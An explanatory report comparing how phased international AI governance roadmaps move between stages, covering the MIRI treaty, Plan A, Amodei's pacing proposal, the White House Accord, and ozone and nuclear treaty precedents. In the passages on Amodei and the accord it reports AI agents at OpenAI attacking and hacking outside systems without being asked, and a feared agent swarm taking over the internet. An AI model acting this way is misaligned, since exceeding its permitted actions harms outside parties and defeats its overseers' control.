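# What moves international AI roadmaps from one phase to the next

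## Phased roadmaps and the parts of a trigger

An international AI roadmap is a proposal for introducing measures on advanced artificial intelligence in phases, each with its own set of obligations. Roadmaps usually begin with talks and information exchanges between the United States and China, then move to limits on what companies and states may build, with inspectors to check compliance. Some end with a controlled easing of those limits. A trigger is the event or condition that should start the next phase, such as a date, a test result, or an accident.

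Authors tend to describe the phases at length and the triggers briefly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sketches six stages, each with a list of measures, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants a long halt to the most dangerous AI development. The paper gives no condition for passing from one stage to the next, beyond a general expectation that states will do more as political will grows, and it calls the sequence hypothetical. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) likewise found that researchers have written a good deal about restrictions but little about when to relax them.

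### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models. American companies make the leading ones, and Finke puts China's best about seven months behind. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through a network on specialized chips and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output improves. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used for this work. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

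Treaty drafters favor compute as a measure because it depends on bulky hardware. Thousands of specialized chips need a building, a power line and a supplier, whereas a training method can be sent by email. So drafters often use a compute threshold (a set number of FLOP above which rules apply) in place of a capability threshold (a defined level of what a system can do), even though capability is what they care about.

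Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but American documents may now use the word more broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "AI". The new term has the old statutory definition of artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives people have set. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

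The new usage had appeared in diplomacy a few days before the order. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' accounts of one agreement from their September summit. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference has no practical effect while the two sides are only talking. But a treaty clause that took effect once "superintelligence" was reached would have to define the term, because the US government now also uses it for ordinary software. Roadmap authors still use the older meaning.

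Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between rivals, uses an illustrative timeline in which full-speed progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. On a path like that, a trigger that fires halfway through the progress leaves governments about three months to act.

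Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Nuclear arms inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron signatures they used to tell missile types apart under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable method can detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens. The nearest substitute is counting chips and monitoring what they run. A confidence-building measure is a more modest step, such as a hotline or an exchange of data, that lowers mistrust without limiting what states may build.

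### Why the measures come in phases

A state that pauses alone eventually loses its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In Gan's scenario, a rival six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, because the rival has relied on the leader's ideas and slows down once the leader stops producing them. Each government will therefore want the other bound too, and will want to verify compliance itself rather than rely on promises, since it will suspect the other of hiding chips.

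Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, depends on monitoring equipment that would take one to two years to prepare, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Paying for that work and letting foreign inspectors try out the results takes political will. Yet *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that effective verification can itself bring agreements about, as it has in the past. Verification and political will therefore depend on each other. Early phases let states start on both by exchanging data and running trial inspections, so that they learn what they can check before any limit depends on the answer. The five-phase path to an international agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) follows this pattern, with tests of new models in the first phase and trial inspections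 of data centers only in the last.

Governments also disagree about whether the danger would justify limits at all. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, a large minority (38%) of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The split is plainer between the US and Chinese leaders. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has said that it must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported from the September summit.

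Governments that disagree about the facts can agree on a trigger without first settling the disagreement. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary can promise to accept limits if a system ever shows a certain ability, because it expects that never to happen. A government that doubts its rival's honesty can promise limits that start only once inspectors are in place. This works only as long as both sides expect to recognize the condition when it is met. A government that signed because it thought the condition would never be met has a reason to deny it when it is.

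Not everyone thinks the later phases are worth drafting yet. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment), Sheehan (2026) judges that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now. He proposes that each country work on safety for its own reasons and use dialogue to learn how well the other understands the risks. Without that information, he argues, leaders on both sides will assume the worst. He would treat binding agreements as a bonus. In a roadmap's terms, this is a first phase with no trigger for moving to the next, and Sheehan concedes that it may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

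Phases also take time, and if a trigger fires late, the next phase may no longer work by the time it begins. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, so the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors must worry about shrinks at the same rate. After three years of confidence-building, they would be looking for sites one twenty-seventh the size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the tasks that verification has to perform and finds that, as sites get smaller, enforcement fails first on hidden facilities.

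### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts: an observation, someone to judge it, a rule for deciding, an automatic consequence, and a default that applies if the trigger never fires. The following clause is invented and shows all five.

> *When the Joint Inspectorate has located 95 percent of the AI chips that each party holds, and both its co-directors have certified this, no party may begin a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from the ninetieth day after the certificate. If the co-directors have issued no certificate by 1 January 2030, the parties shall continue to notify each other of such runs.*

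The thing observed is a proportion, so someone must establish the total. If each party declares its own total, a party can score 100 percent by leaving out its hidden chips. If the total is meant to include every chip a party has, it must be known independently of that party's declaration. Public evidence is not enough to establish it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with a right of entry would do better, but it is unclear whether they could reach 95 percent or know that they had.

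The judges are the two co-directors. The drafters could instead have named a panel of outside scientists or let each government judge for itself. The decision rule requires the 95 percent mark and both signatures. If each party appoints one co-director, this rule gives each government a veto. If one signature were enough, either side could impose the ban on the other, and probably neither would sign the treaty.

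A ban follows ninety days later, with no further vote. The clause forbids parties to *begin* a run, so a company that starts an enormous one on day 89 may finish it. Exempting what already exists when a rule takes effect is called grandfathering. It encourages a rush to the threshold, in which developers speed up their work to be better placed when the limit arrives.

Under the default, notification continues. This suits a government that dislikes the ban, since its co-director need only keep finding the evidence inadequate. The drafters could make 1 January 2030 a backstop date, when the next phase starts or the parties must make a decision, even if the main trigger has not fired. If the ban started automatically on that date, withholding a signature would not prevent it, but the ban would start without the verification that was supposed to make it tolerable.

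Real texts often lack some of these parts. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for warnings about AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, by mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Tightening, loosening and merely meeting

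The invented clause further restricts what states may do once it fires, but other triggers loosen restrictions. Finke calls these relaxation conditions. They raise a limit, such as the permitted amount of training compute, and so move the agreement into its next phase. The most extreme kind ends the agreement permanently. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their proposed halt, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

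A company that wants to build AI gains from delay if a trigger tightens limits, because it can keep developing each time certification is missed. If a trigger loosens limits, the same company wants the condition met as soon as possible, because the limits stay in place until then. Finke expects developers to put substantial effort into satisfying a relaxation condition regardless of its intent, and warns that others may work to keep an agreement in force after safe development has become possible. A loosening trigger that fires too early could also do more harm than a tightening one. A ban that starts a year early loses a year of benefits, but a later decision can lift it. Lifting a limit a year early could, if the more serious estimates of risk are right, allow someone to train a system that no one can control afterwards.

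Triggers also differ in how much they settle in advance. An automatic trigger, like the ban on the ninetieth day, takes effect without another decision. A deliberative trigger only requires states to meet and decide. The draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil, reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), uses a deliberative trigger for its compute threshold, which the parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review. Scher and colleagues provide for a review conference every three years. Amendments would need consensus in a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block a change even though the conference must take place.

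Some designs mix the two. Finke discusses an agreement with a fixed term that expires unless the signatories vote to extend it. The states still deliberate, but those that want to keep the limits have to win the vote.

An automatic trigger can hold a government to a promise it has come to regret. This is its advantage over a conference, but also a reason for a government to refuse to sign. Drafters must also choose the right number years ahead, while the technology keeps changing. A conference can correct an outdated number, but it can also end without changing it.

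### Four kinds of trigger

Proposals draw on four kinds of trigger. A date trigger fires on a set day, whatever has happened by then. A capability trigger fires when an AI system can do a defined task, or when its training compute passes a threshold used as a proxy for that ability. A verification trigger fires when the parties can check each other well enough to make limits worthwhile. A crisis trigger fires after a disaster or a warning shot. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger while there is still time to respond.

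For any trigger, one has to ask whether rival states could see the event and whether they would then agree that it had occurred. Two governments may watch the same accident and disagree over whether an AI system caused it. Finke describes a recurring trade-off between how closely a condition tracks the real level of risk and how easily it can be established beyond dispute. Progress in making AI safe tracks risk closely but is hard to establish. Dates are the clearest example of the opposite problem, because everyone can agree that a date has arrived but the date provides no information about AI.

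Another question is how a party could game the trigger, whether by hiding the evidence, meeting only the letter of the condition or rushing to act before it fires. A further question is what happens if the trigger never fires. A verification trigger can stall because one side keeps finding the inspections inadequate. A crisis trigger may never fire because no accident happens, or because the first accident is so large that the next phase no longer matters.

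## How the main roadmaps are staged

Few of the roadmaps published since 2024 fully specify what triggers the move from one phase to the next. Most list their phases in order and let governments move on when they feel ready. They also differ on whom to involve first. Some begin with a deal between the United States and China, while others start with companies or allies and bring in China at the end.

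### Stages without stated triggers

Scher and colleagues drafted a complete treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an appendix, they describe six stages by which the world might get from today's politics to that treaty. They do not recommend this path, though they took into account how earlier confidence-building agreements developed.

In stage one, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration renouncing certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both countries begin tracking chips and fund early research on verification.

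In stage two, senior officials get a secure line to each other. Each government also sends the other a confidential yearly account of its most consequential systems, covering their purpose, capabilities, hardware, and data center locations. The algorithms and weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) stay secret. Each side gives notice before starting a very large training run.

In stage three, the two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing. No one has to stop training anything until stage four, when the whole treaty takes effect all at once. The treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must house it in a monitored facility. The treaty also restricts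 research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier. In stage five, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in stage six it applies the solutions and builds superintelligence.

A reader can guess at some of the conditions that the appendix leaves out. Success in the stage-three tests looks like the natural trigger for stage four, because the tests should show whether the parties could confirm compliance later. But the authors set no pass mark and don't name anyone to grade the tests. Stage six depends on solving a list of problems that the authors say could look different once more is known about superintelligence. So the United States and China could reach the end of stage five and disagree about which problems they had set out to solve.

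If the process stalls in the first three stages, both countries can go on building more powerful AI. If it stalls in stage five, the halt continues, because the treaty has no end date. The authors accept that the halt could last decades. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters within that time.

Scher and colleagues recognize that trigger points for safety measures are missing, and they list research into them among the things governments could start on now. They also want a team inside the US government to identify important milestones in AI development and plan for each one before it arrives. They expect hardware to spread and supply chains to become less concentrated, so the early stages have a deadline of sorts, though no one knows when it is.

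Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a more gradual path in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024). He describes four institutions, each with its own phases, starting with regulation inside each country. At first, a company only has to notify its government before a very large training run. Later, it files a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually, it may need the regulator's permission to begin.

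The rules on data centers also tighten in stages. Companies first report their large sites, and then auditors receive anonymized reports on chip use. One method is to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge and time the reply, since a late reply may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared run. Physical inspections could follow. Belfield envisions a similar progression for security and for the release of finished models. Companies first share their own safety tests, then outside testers repeat them, and finally regulators may decide whether a risky model can go on sale.

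Each of these rules tightens "over time", as AI systems become more capable and the risks rise. In effect, capability is the trigger, but Belfield does not identify the ability that would move the rules from notification to a safety case, or the official who would notice it. The only number he gives, the threshold for extra scrutiny, moves in the opposite direction. He expects it to rise over the years from the then-current 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP so that it still covers only a handful of frontier systems.

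His other institutions are an international agency, an agreement on chips, and an American-led partnership to develop AI with allies. The chip agreement starts with a registry of advanced chips, then adds random audits, and later security features built into the chips. It also contains the paper's clearest trigger, which would let a state import advanced chips only after the international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The triggering event is certification, the agency decides whether a state qualifies, and a state without certification gets no chips by default. But the rule applies to importing states one at a time. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and its pressure on China would weaken each year as China's own chip industry grows.

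In the partnership, the allies begin with a pilot project and use its results to help decide how quickly to invest more. They then absorb the remaining projects, and make agreements with adversaries only in the fifth and last phase. By then China would face a large joint project it had no part in designing, and would have to decide whether to trust information mostly from the project's members.

Belfield relies on momentum to move governments from one phase to the next, expecting the first structures to create pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riders. His domestic phases build partly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Relying on momentum leaves the plan with no way to respond when a government reverses a step.

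### Plan A and its pause

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario, a detailed imaginary history of the years up to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for an earlier scenario that ended in disaster, published it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on 9 July. The scenario is primarily a recommendation. Its six authors do not expect governments to follow it, but they are predicting what would happen if governments did.

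The first transition comes in 2029, when the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project chose a year only because a scenario needs a timeline, not because the date itself is a trigger, and would like something similar to happen soon. In announcing the scenario, the group said superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, about a year after the deal, if the two governments had not acted.

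This phase begins with a political choice. An American president would face that choice in 2028 or 2029, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The deal could easily come too late. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, so a deal in 2029 would arrive after the start of the process it was supposed to prevent.

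Once the deal is in place, the two governments find and license the chips. They tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and they send auditors from both countries to check. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. This openness lets rivals catch up, which is one of the plan's aims because it would help keep a few people from controlling the only powerful AI.

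AI development during this period is slower than in an uncontrolled race, but still fast. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Countries then limit growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for compute, in which governments set the total and holders can trade shares of it.

Development pauses in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", roughly systems that can do the work of the best human experts faster and more cheaply. The trigger is a capability level, and open research should help each country see how close the others are to it. But the plan has no single global regulator. Each government controls its own companies and checks on everyone else's. If the US government thought a Chinese system had reached that level and the Chinese government disagreed, they would have to settle it between themselves.

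In the next phase, the world moves on to superintelligence in 2040 if researchers have solved alignment. Otherwise, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a vast number of expert-level AI systems could do it in a few years, as long as those systems were themselves aligned and honest. The plan therefore pauses when AI is capable enough to help solve alignment. Its weakest assumption is that people could trust the AI systems' alignment research before knowing how to align anything more capable.

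Kokotajlo pictures hundreds of Chinese and American officials talking all the time and planning the next moves together, rather than their governments signing a treaty and then waiting for its conditions to be met. His model is the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when their staffs coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. He also expects several unplanned halts on the way to superintelligence, when developers would have to reassess their work or restart training with a different design.

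Officials in constant contact can respond to developments that treaty drafters didn't foresee, which helps when the technology changes this quickly. But a phase can change only while both governments are still cooperating. If they stop, Plan A calls for the parties to destroy the data centers built since the deal, so that a renewed race would start from roughly the level of computing power that existed at the time of the deal.

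One commenter on the announcement thought Plan A monitored the wrong thing. Researchers might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, the commenter argued, and the plan's openness would then spread it everywhere. Another reader replied that the plan includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The dispute matters for triggers because, if everyone publishes, rivals can see a capability threshold approaching but can also copy whatever discovery brings it closer. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict the research itself, which leaves inspectors to find out what scientists are doing in private. Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his institutions too.

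*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes Plan S, one of several alternatives to Plan A, as a complete and permanent pause, and Plan A as closer to an arms control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. Plan A needs several triggers to go right in turn, whereas a permanent pause would need only one to start it. Its authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

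### Starting with companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, the first of which companies can take without any government. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the first step, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and suggests METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, as one candidate. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own, and Amodei calls on governments to require the same of its competitors.

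In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so the companies would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as the problem of verifying compliance allows.

Amodei writes that the steps need not come strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. But he describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, which in practice makes them close to a precondition for the other two steps. Unlike a trigger, they would not automatically set the other steps in motion. Even if every American company let evaluators in, no government would have to begin talks with China.

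This looseness suits the first step, which one company can take without waiting for a rival, but it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's reasons for acting. He thinks that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026 because AI now helps build its successors. He also points to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The global step has no date and would probably take longer than that. He hopes that pacing would allow an extra year or two of work on alignment, and most of that time would have to come from the first two steps.

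Kokotajlo has also moved toward acting domestically first, telling Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. One rule he has in mind would reserve 80 percent of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20 percent for research and development. Like Gan, he thinks an American slowdown would slow China as well. If he is right, the United States could begin the first phase without a deal and lose less of its lead than critics of a unilateral pause expect. It would still need a way to decide how long to wait for China's answer and what to do if China refuses.

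### Conditional treaties and Chinese proposals

The campaign group ControlAI published an early three-phase plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. In the first phase, Safety, countries pass measures strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase, Stability, creates international institutions so that the ban does not collapse under geopolitical rivalry. In the third, Flourishing, scientists work on powerful AI that people can control. Each phase depends on the success of the one before, but the plan leaves open how anyone would know that the international system was stable enough for the third phase to begin.

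*International Agreements on AI Safety*, the 2025 review by Scholefield and co-authors, ends by proposing a treaty that sets a condition for continuing development instead of a long sequence of phases. Training above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model, the developer's security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A developer that passes can continue, so development is the default, whereas the MIRI treaty makes the halt the default. The proposal depends heavily on whether American and Chinese institutes would accept each other's judgment of which risks are unacceptable.

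China's official proposals are not divided into phases. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 sets out principles. Its action plan of July 2025 lists areas for cooperation and calls for a new international organization, but does not set an order for these measures.

Chinese scientists have come closer to proposing a trigger in joint work with foreign colleagues. In Venice in September 2024, a group including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that calls AI safety a global public good. It proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to give their own country's authorities much stronger evidence of safety. The statement also calls for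 research on verification, so that states could check one another's claims. In the meantime, each government would judge its own developers. That makes the proposal easier for China and the United States to accept, but it also gives each less reason to rely on it.

### What companies and governments have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia.

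The accord describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
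3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Trump described it to reporters as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the company's own board, and none of the four layers obliges a company to stop training. The outside audit resembles Amodei's first step, but he asked for evaluators with continuous access, while the accord calls only for an assessment of whether the controls work. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which covers part of his second step but not its limit on the rate of progress.

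In the text, the signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they set no date or triggering event for this possible next phase. They already seem to disagree about whether there should be one. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled and announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

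Events that day also raised doubts about self-policing. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee could help with this problem if its members are independent enough to overrule the executives, but people outside the company might not know whether they had done so.

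The United States and China have agreed only on measures that belong to the earliest phases of a roadmap. The September summit produced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel resembles the secure line in the second MIRI stage, but it lacks the yearly disclosures and advance notice of training runs that accompany that line in the MIRI plan. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* promise an exchange of views and do not mention later limits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The talks had not taken place by 17 November, when EconoTimes wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own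 models.

The White House probably does not see these measures as the start of a sequence. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down appeals for closer cooperation. The dialogue can continue without closer cooperation, but the roadmaps that begin with a deal between Washington and Beijing include no trigger that would turn the dialogue into a deal.

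### The proposals side by side

The table includes the White House Accord for comparison, although it is an existing commitment and has only one definite phase.

| Proposal | Phases | Trigger for each step | Judge | Stated default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Declaration and chip tracking; disclosures and notice of training runs; negotiation and tests; treaty in force; work on safety problems; superintelligence | None stated. Success in tests and in safety research is implied | None for the stages. An executive council led by the US and China governs the treaty once in force | None before the treaty. Afterwards the halt has unlimited duration |
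| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | US-China deal; controlled and open development; pause; superintelligence in 2040 | Political decision, set in 2029; AI that outperforms top experts; alignment solved | Each government for its own companies, with the others able to verify | The pause continues indefinitely. If the deal collapses, new data centers are destroyed |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei) | Embedded evaluators; coordination among democracies; global coordination | No strict order. Anthropic began step one by its own decision; parts of step two need government support | Outside evaluators check company promises | Anthropic's commitment to step one does not depend on others |
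| Four institutions (Belfield) | Separate phases for domestic rules, an international agency, a chip agreement and an allied partnership | Domestic rules tighten as capability and risk rise; certification opens access to chips; pilot results inform investment | Domestic regulators; the agency for certification | An uncertified state cannot import advanced chips |
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | Safety; Stability; Flourishing | Success of the previous phase | None named | First-phase measures should hold for 20 years |
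| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and co-authors) | Audited development; pause if necessary | Training above a compute threshold starts audits; unacceptable risk allows a pause | Network of AI safety institutes | Development continues under oversight |
| Venice statement (Chinese and foreign scientists) | Limited testing; stronger proof of safety | A model passes an early-warning threshold | Each country's own authorities | Limited testing continues |
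| White House Accord | Voluntary checks; possible legislation | None for legislation | Company boards, with outside auditors | Voluntary checks continue |

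## Fixed dates and scheduled reviews

Roadmaps use dates in three ways. A deadline is a date by which governments are supposed to reach an agreement, and they can miss it. A scheduled change is written into an existing agreement, so a limit tightens on the set date without another vote. A review conference is a meeting the parties must hold to examine how an agreement is working, but it can end without a decision.

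Governments can disagree about what was due by a fixed date, and they may ignore the date if missing it has no consequences. Two older treaties show how much these details matter. The Montreal Protocol included a procedure for changing its dates, and its members repeatedly made them earlier. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's scheduled reviews mostly required members to meet, and more than half of the review conferences up to 2022 ended without an agreed text.

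### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under its original timetable, industrialized countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993, and cut it by half from mid-1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer.

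The last cut would go ahead unless the parties voted to cancel it by a two-thirds majority that also accounted for two-thirds of consumption. A government that disliked the cut therefore had to assemble a very large coalition, while the cut's supporters did not need to do anything.

The drafters also expected the limits to go out of date, so Article 6 required the parties to assess them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The parties can then make an "adjustment", which changes the dates or quantities for chemicals already on the list. They must try for consensus first, but a two-thirds majority is enough if that fails. Since the 1990s, that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrialized ones. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice,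 including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties used the procedure almost at once. In London in 1990, they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the phase-out forward to the start of 1996. In 2007, they brought the phase-out of HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, forward by ten years. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

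The schedule was only one reason the CFC phase-out worked. Chemical companies found substitutes sooner than many had expected, which made an earlier date easier to accept. Scientists could also check the results without entering a factory. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, researchers noticed the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. They could not detect a secret AI training run this way.

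Even this procedure, which diplomats regard as quick, takes about 18 months in the regular sequence. The experts start work at least a year before the assessment, and an adjustment becomes binding six months after notice. That was fast enough for gases that stay in the atmosphere for decades, but in Gan's illustrative timeline, AI would overtake human scientists in the same amount of time.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

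The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Most of its members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that had exploded one before 1967 promise to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty required a review conference after five years and let a majority of members call further ones at five-year intervals, which they have always done. By custom, the conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any member can block them.

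Of the ten conferences held between 1975 and 2022, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 agreed on a final document reviewing the treaty. In 2015, the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the text because of its plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops were occupying. Neither dispute was about whether the treaty's basic bargain should continue. When a review requires consensus, every member has a chance to raise its most pressing grievance, and the review can fail as a result.

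The treaty's obligations stayed the same after both failed and successful conferences, since even a successful conference's final document contains only political promises. The 2000 conference agreed on 13 practical steps toward disarmament, including preserving and strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and Russia, but the United States withdrew from that treaty two years later.

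The 1995 conference had a different purpose. Article X required the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision required a majority of all parties, and ending the treaty was not an option. Canada gathered more than 100 co-sponsors for indefinite extension, which showed that it had majority support, and the conference adopted it on 11 May without a vote.

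In return for this show of unity, supporters of indefinite extension accepted a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for the Middle East zone over which the 2015 conference would fail. One of the goals was a ban on nuclear tests by the end of 1996. Negotiators finished the text in time, and when India blocked it in Geneva, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The deadline produced a treaty text and many signatures, but the ban is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

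The members that wanted faster disarmament had leverage in 1995 because the nuclear powers needed a decision from them. After the extension became permanent, those members had nothing comparable to withhold at later conferences. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for AI has the same weakness, because it has no end date and its review conferences don't have to change anything.

### A deadline for red lines

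Campaigners have set the best-known deadline for an international AI agreement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree on what AI must never do or be used for, and to have the agreement operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

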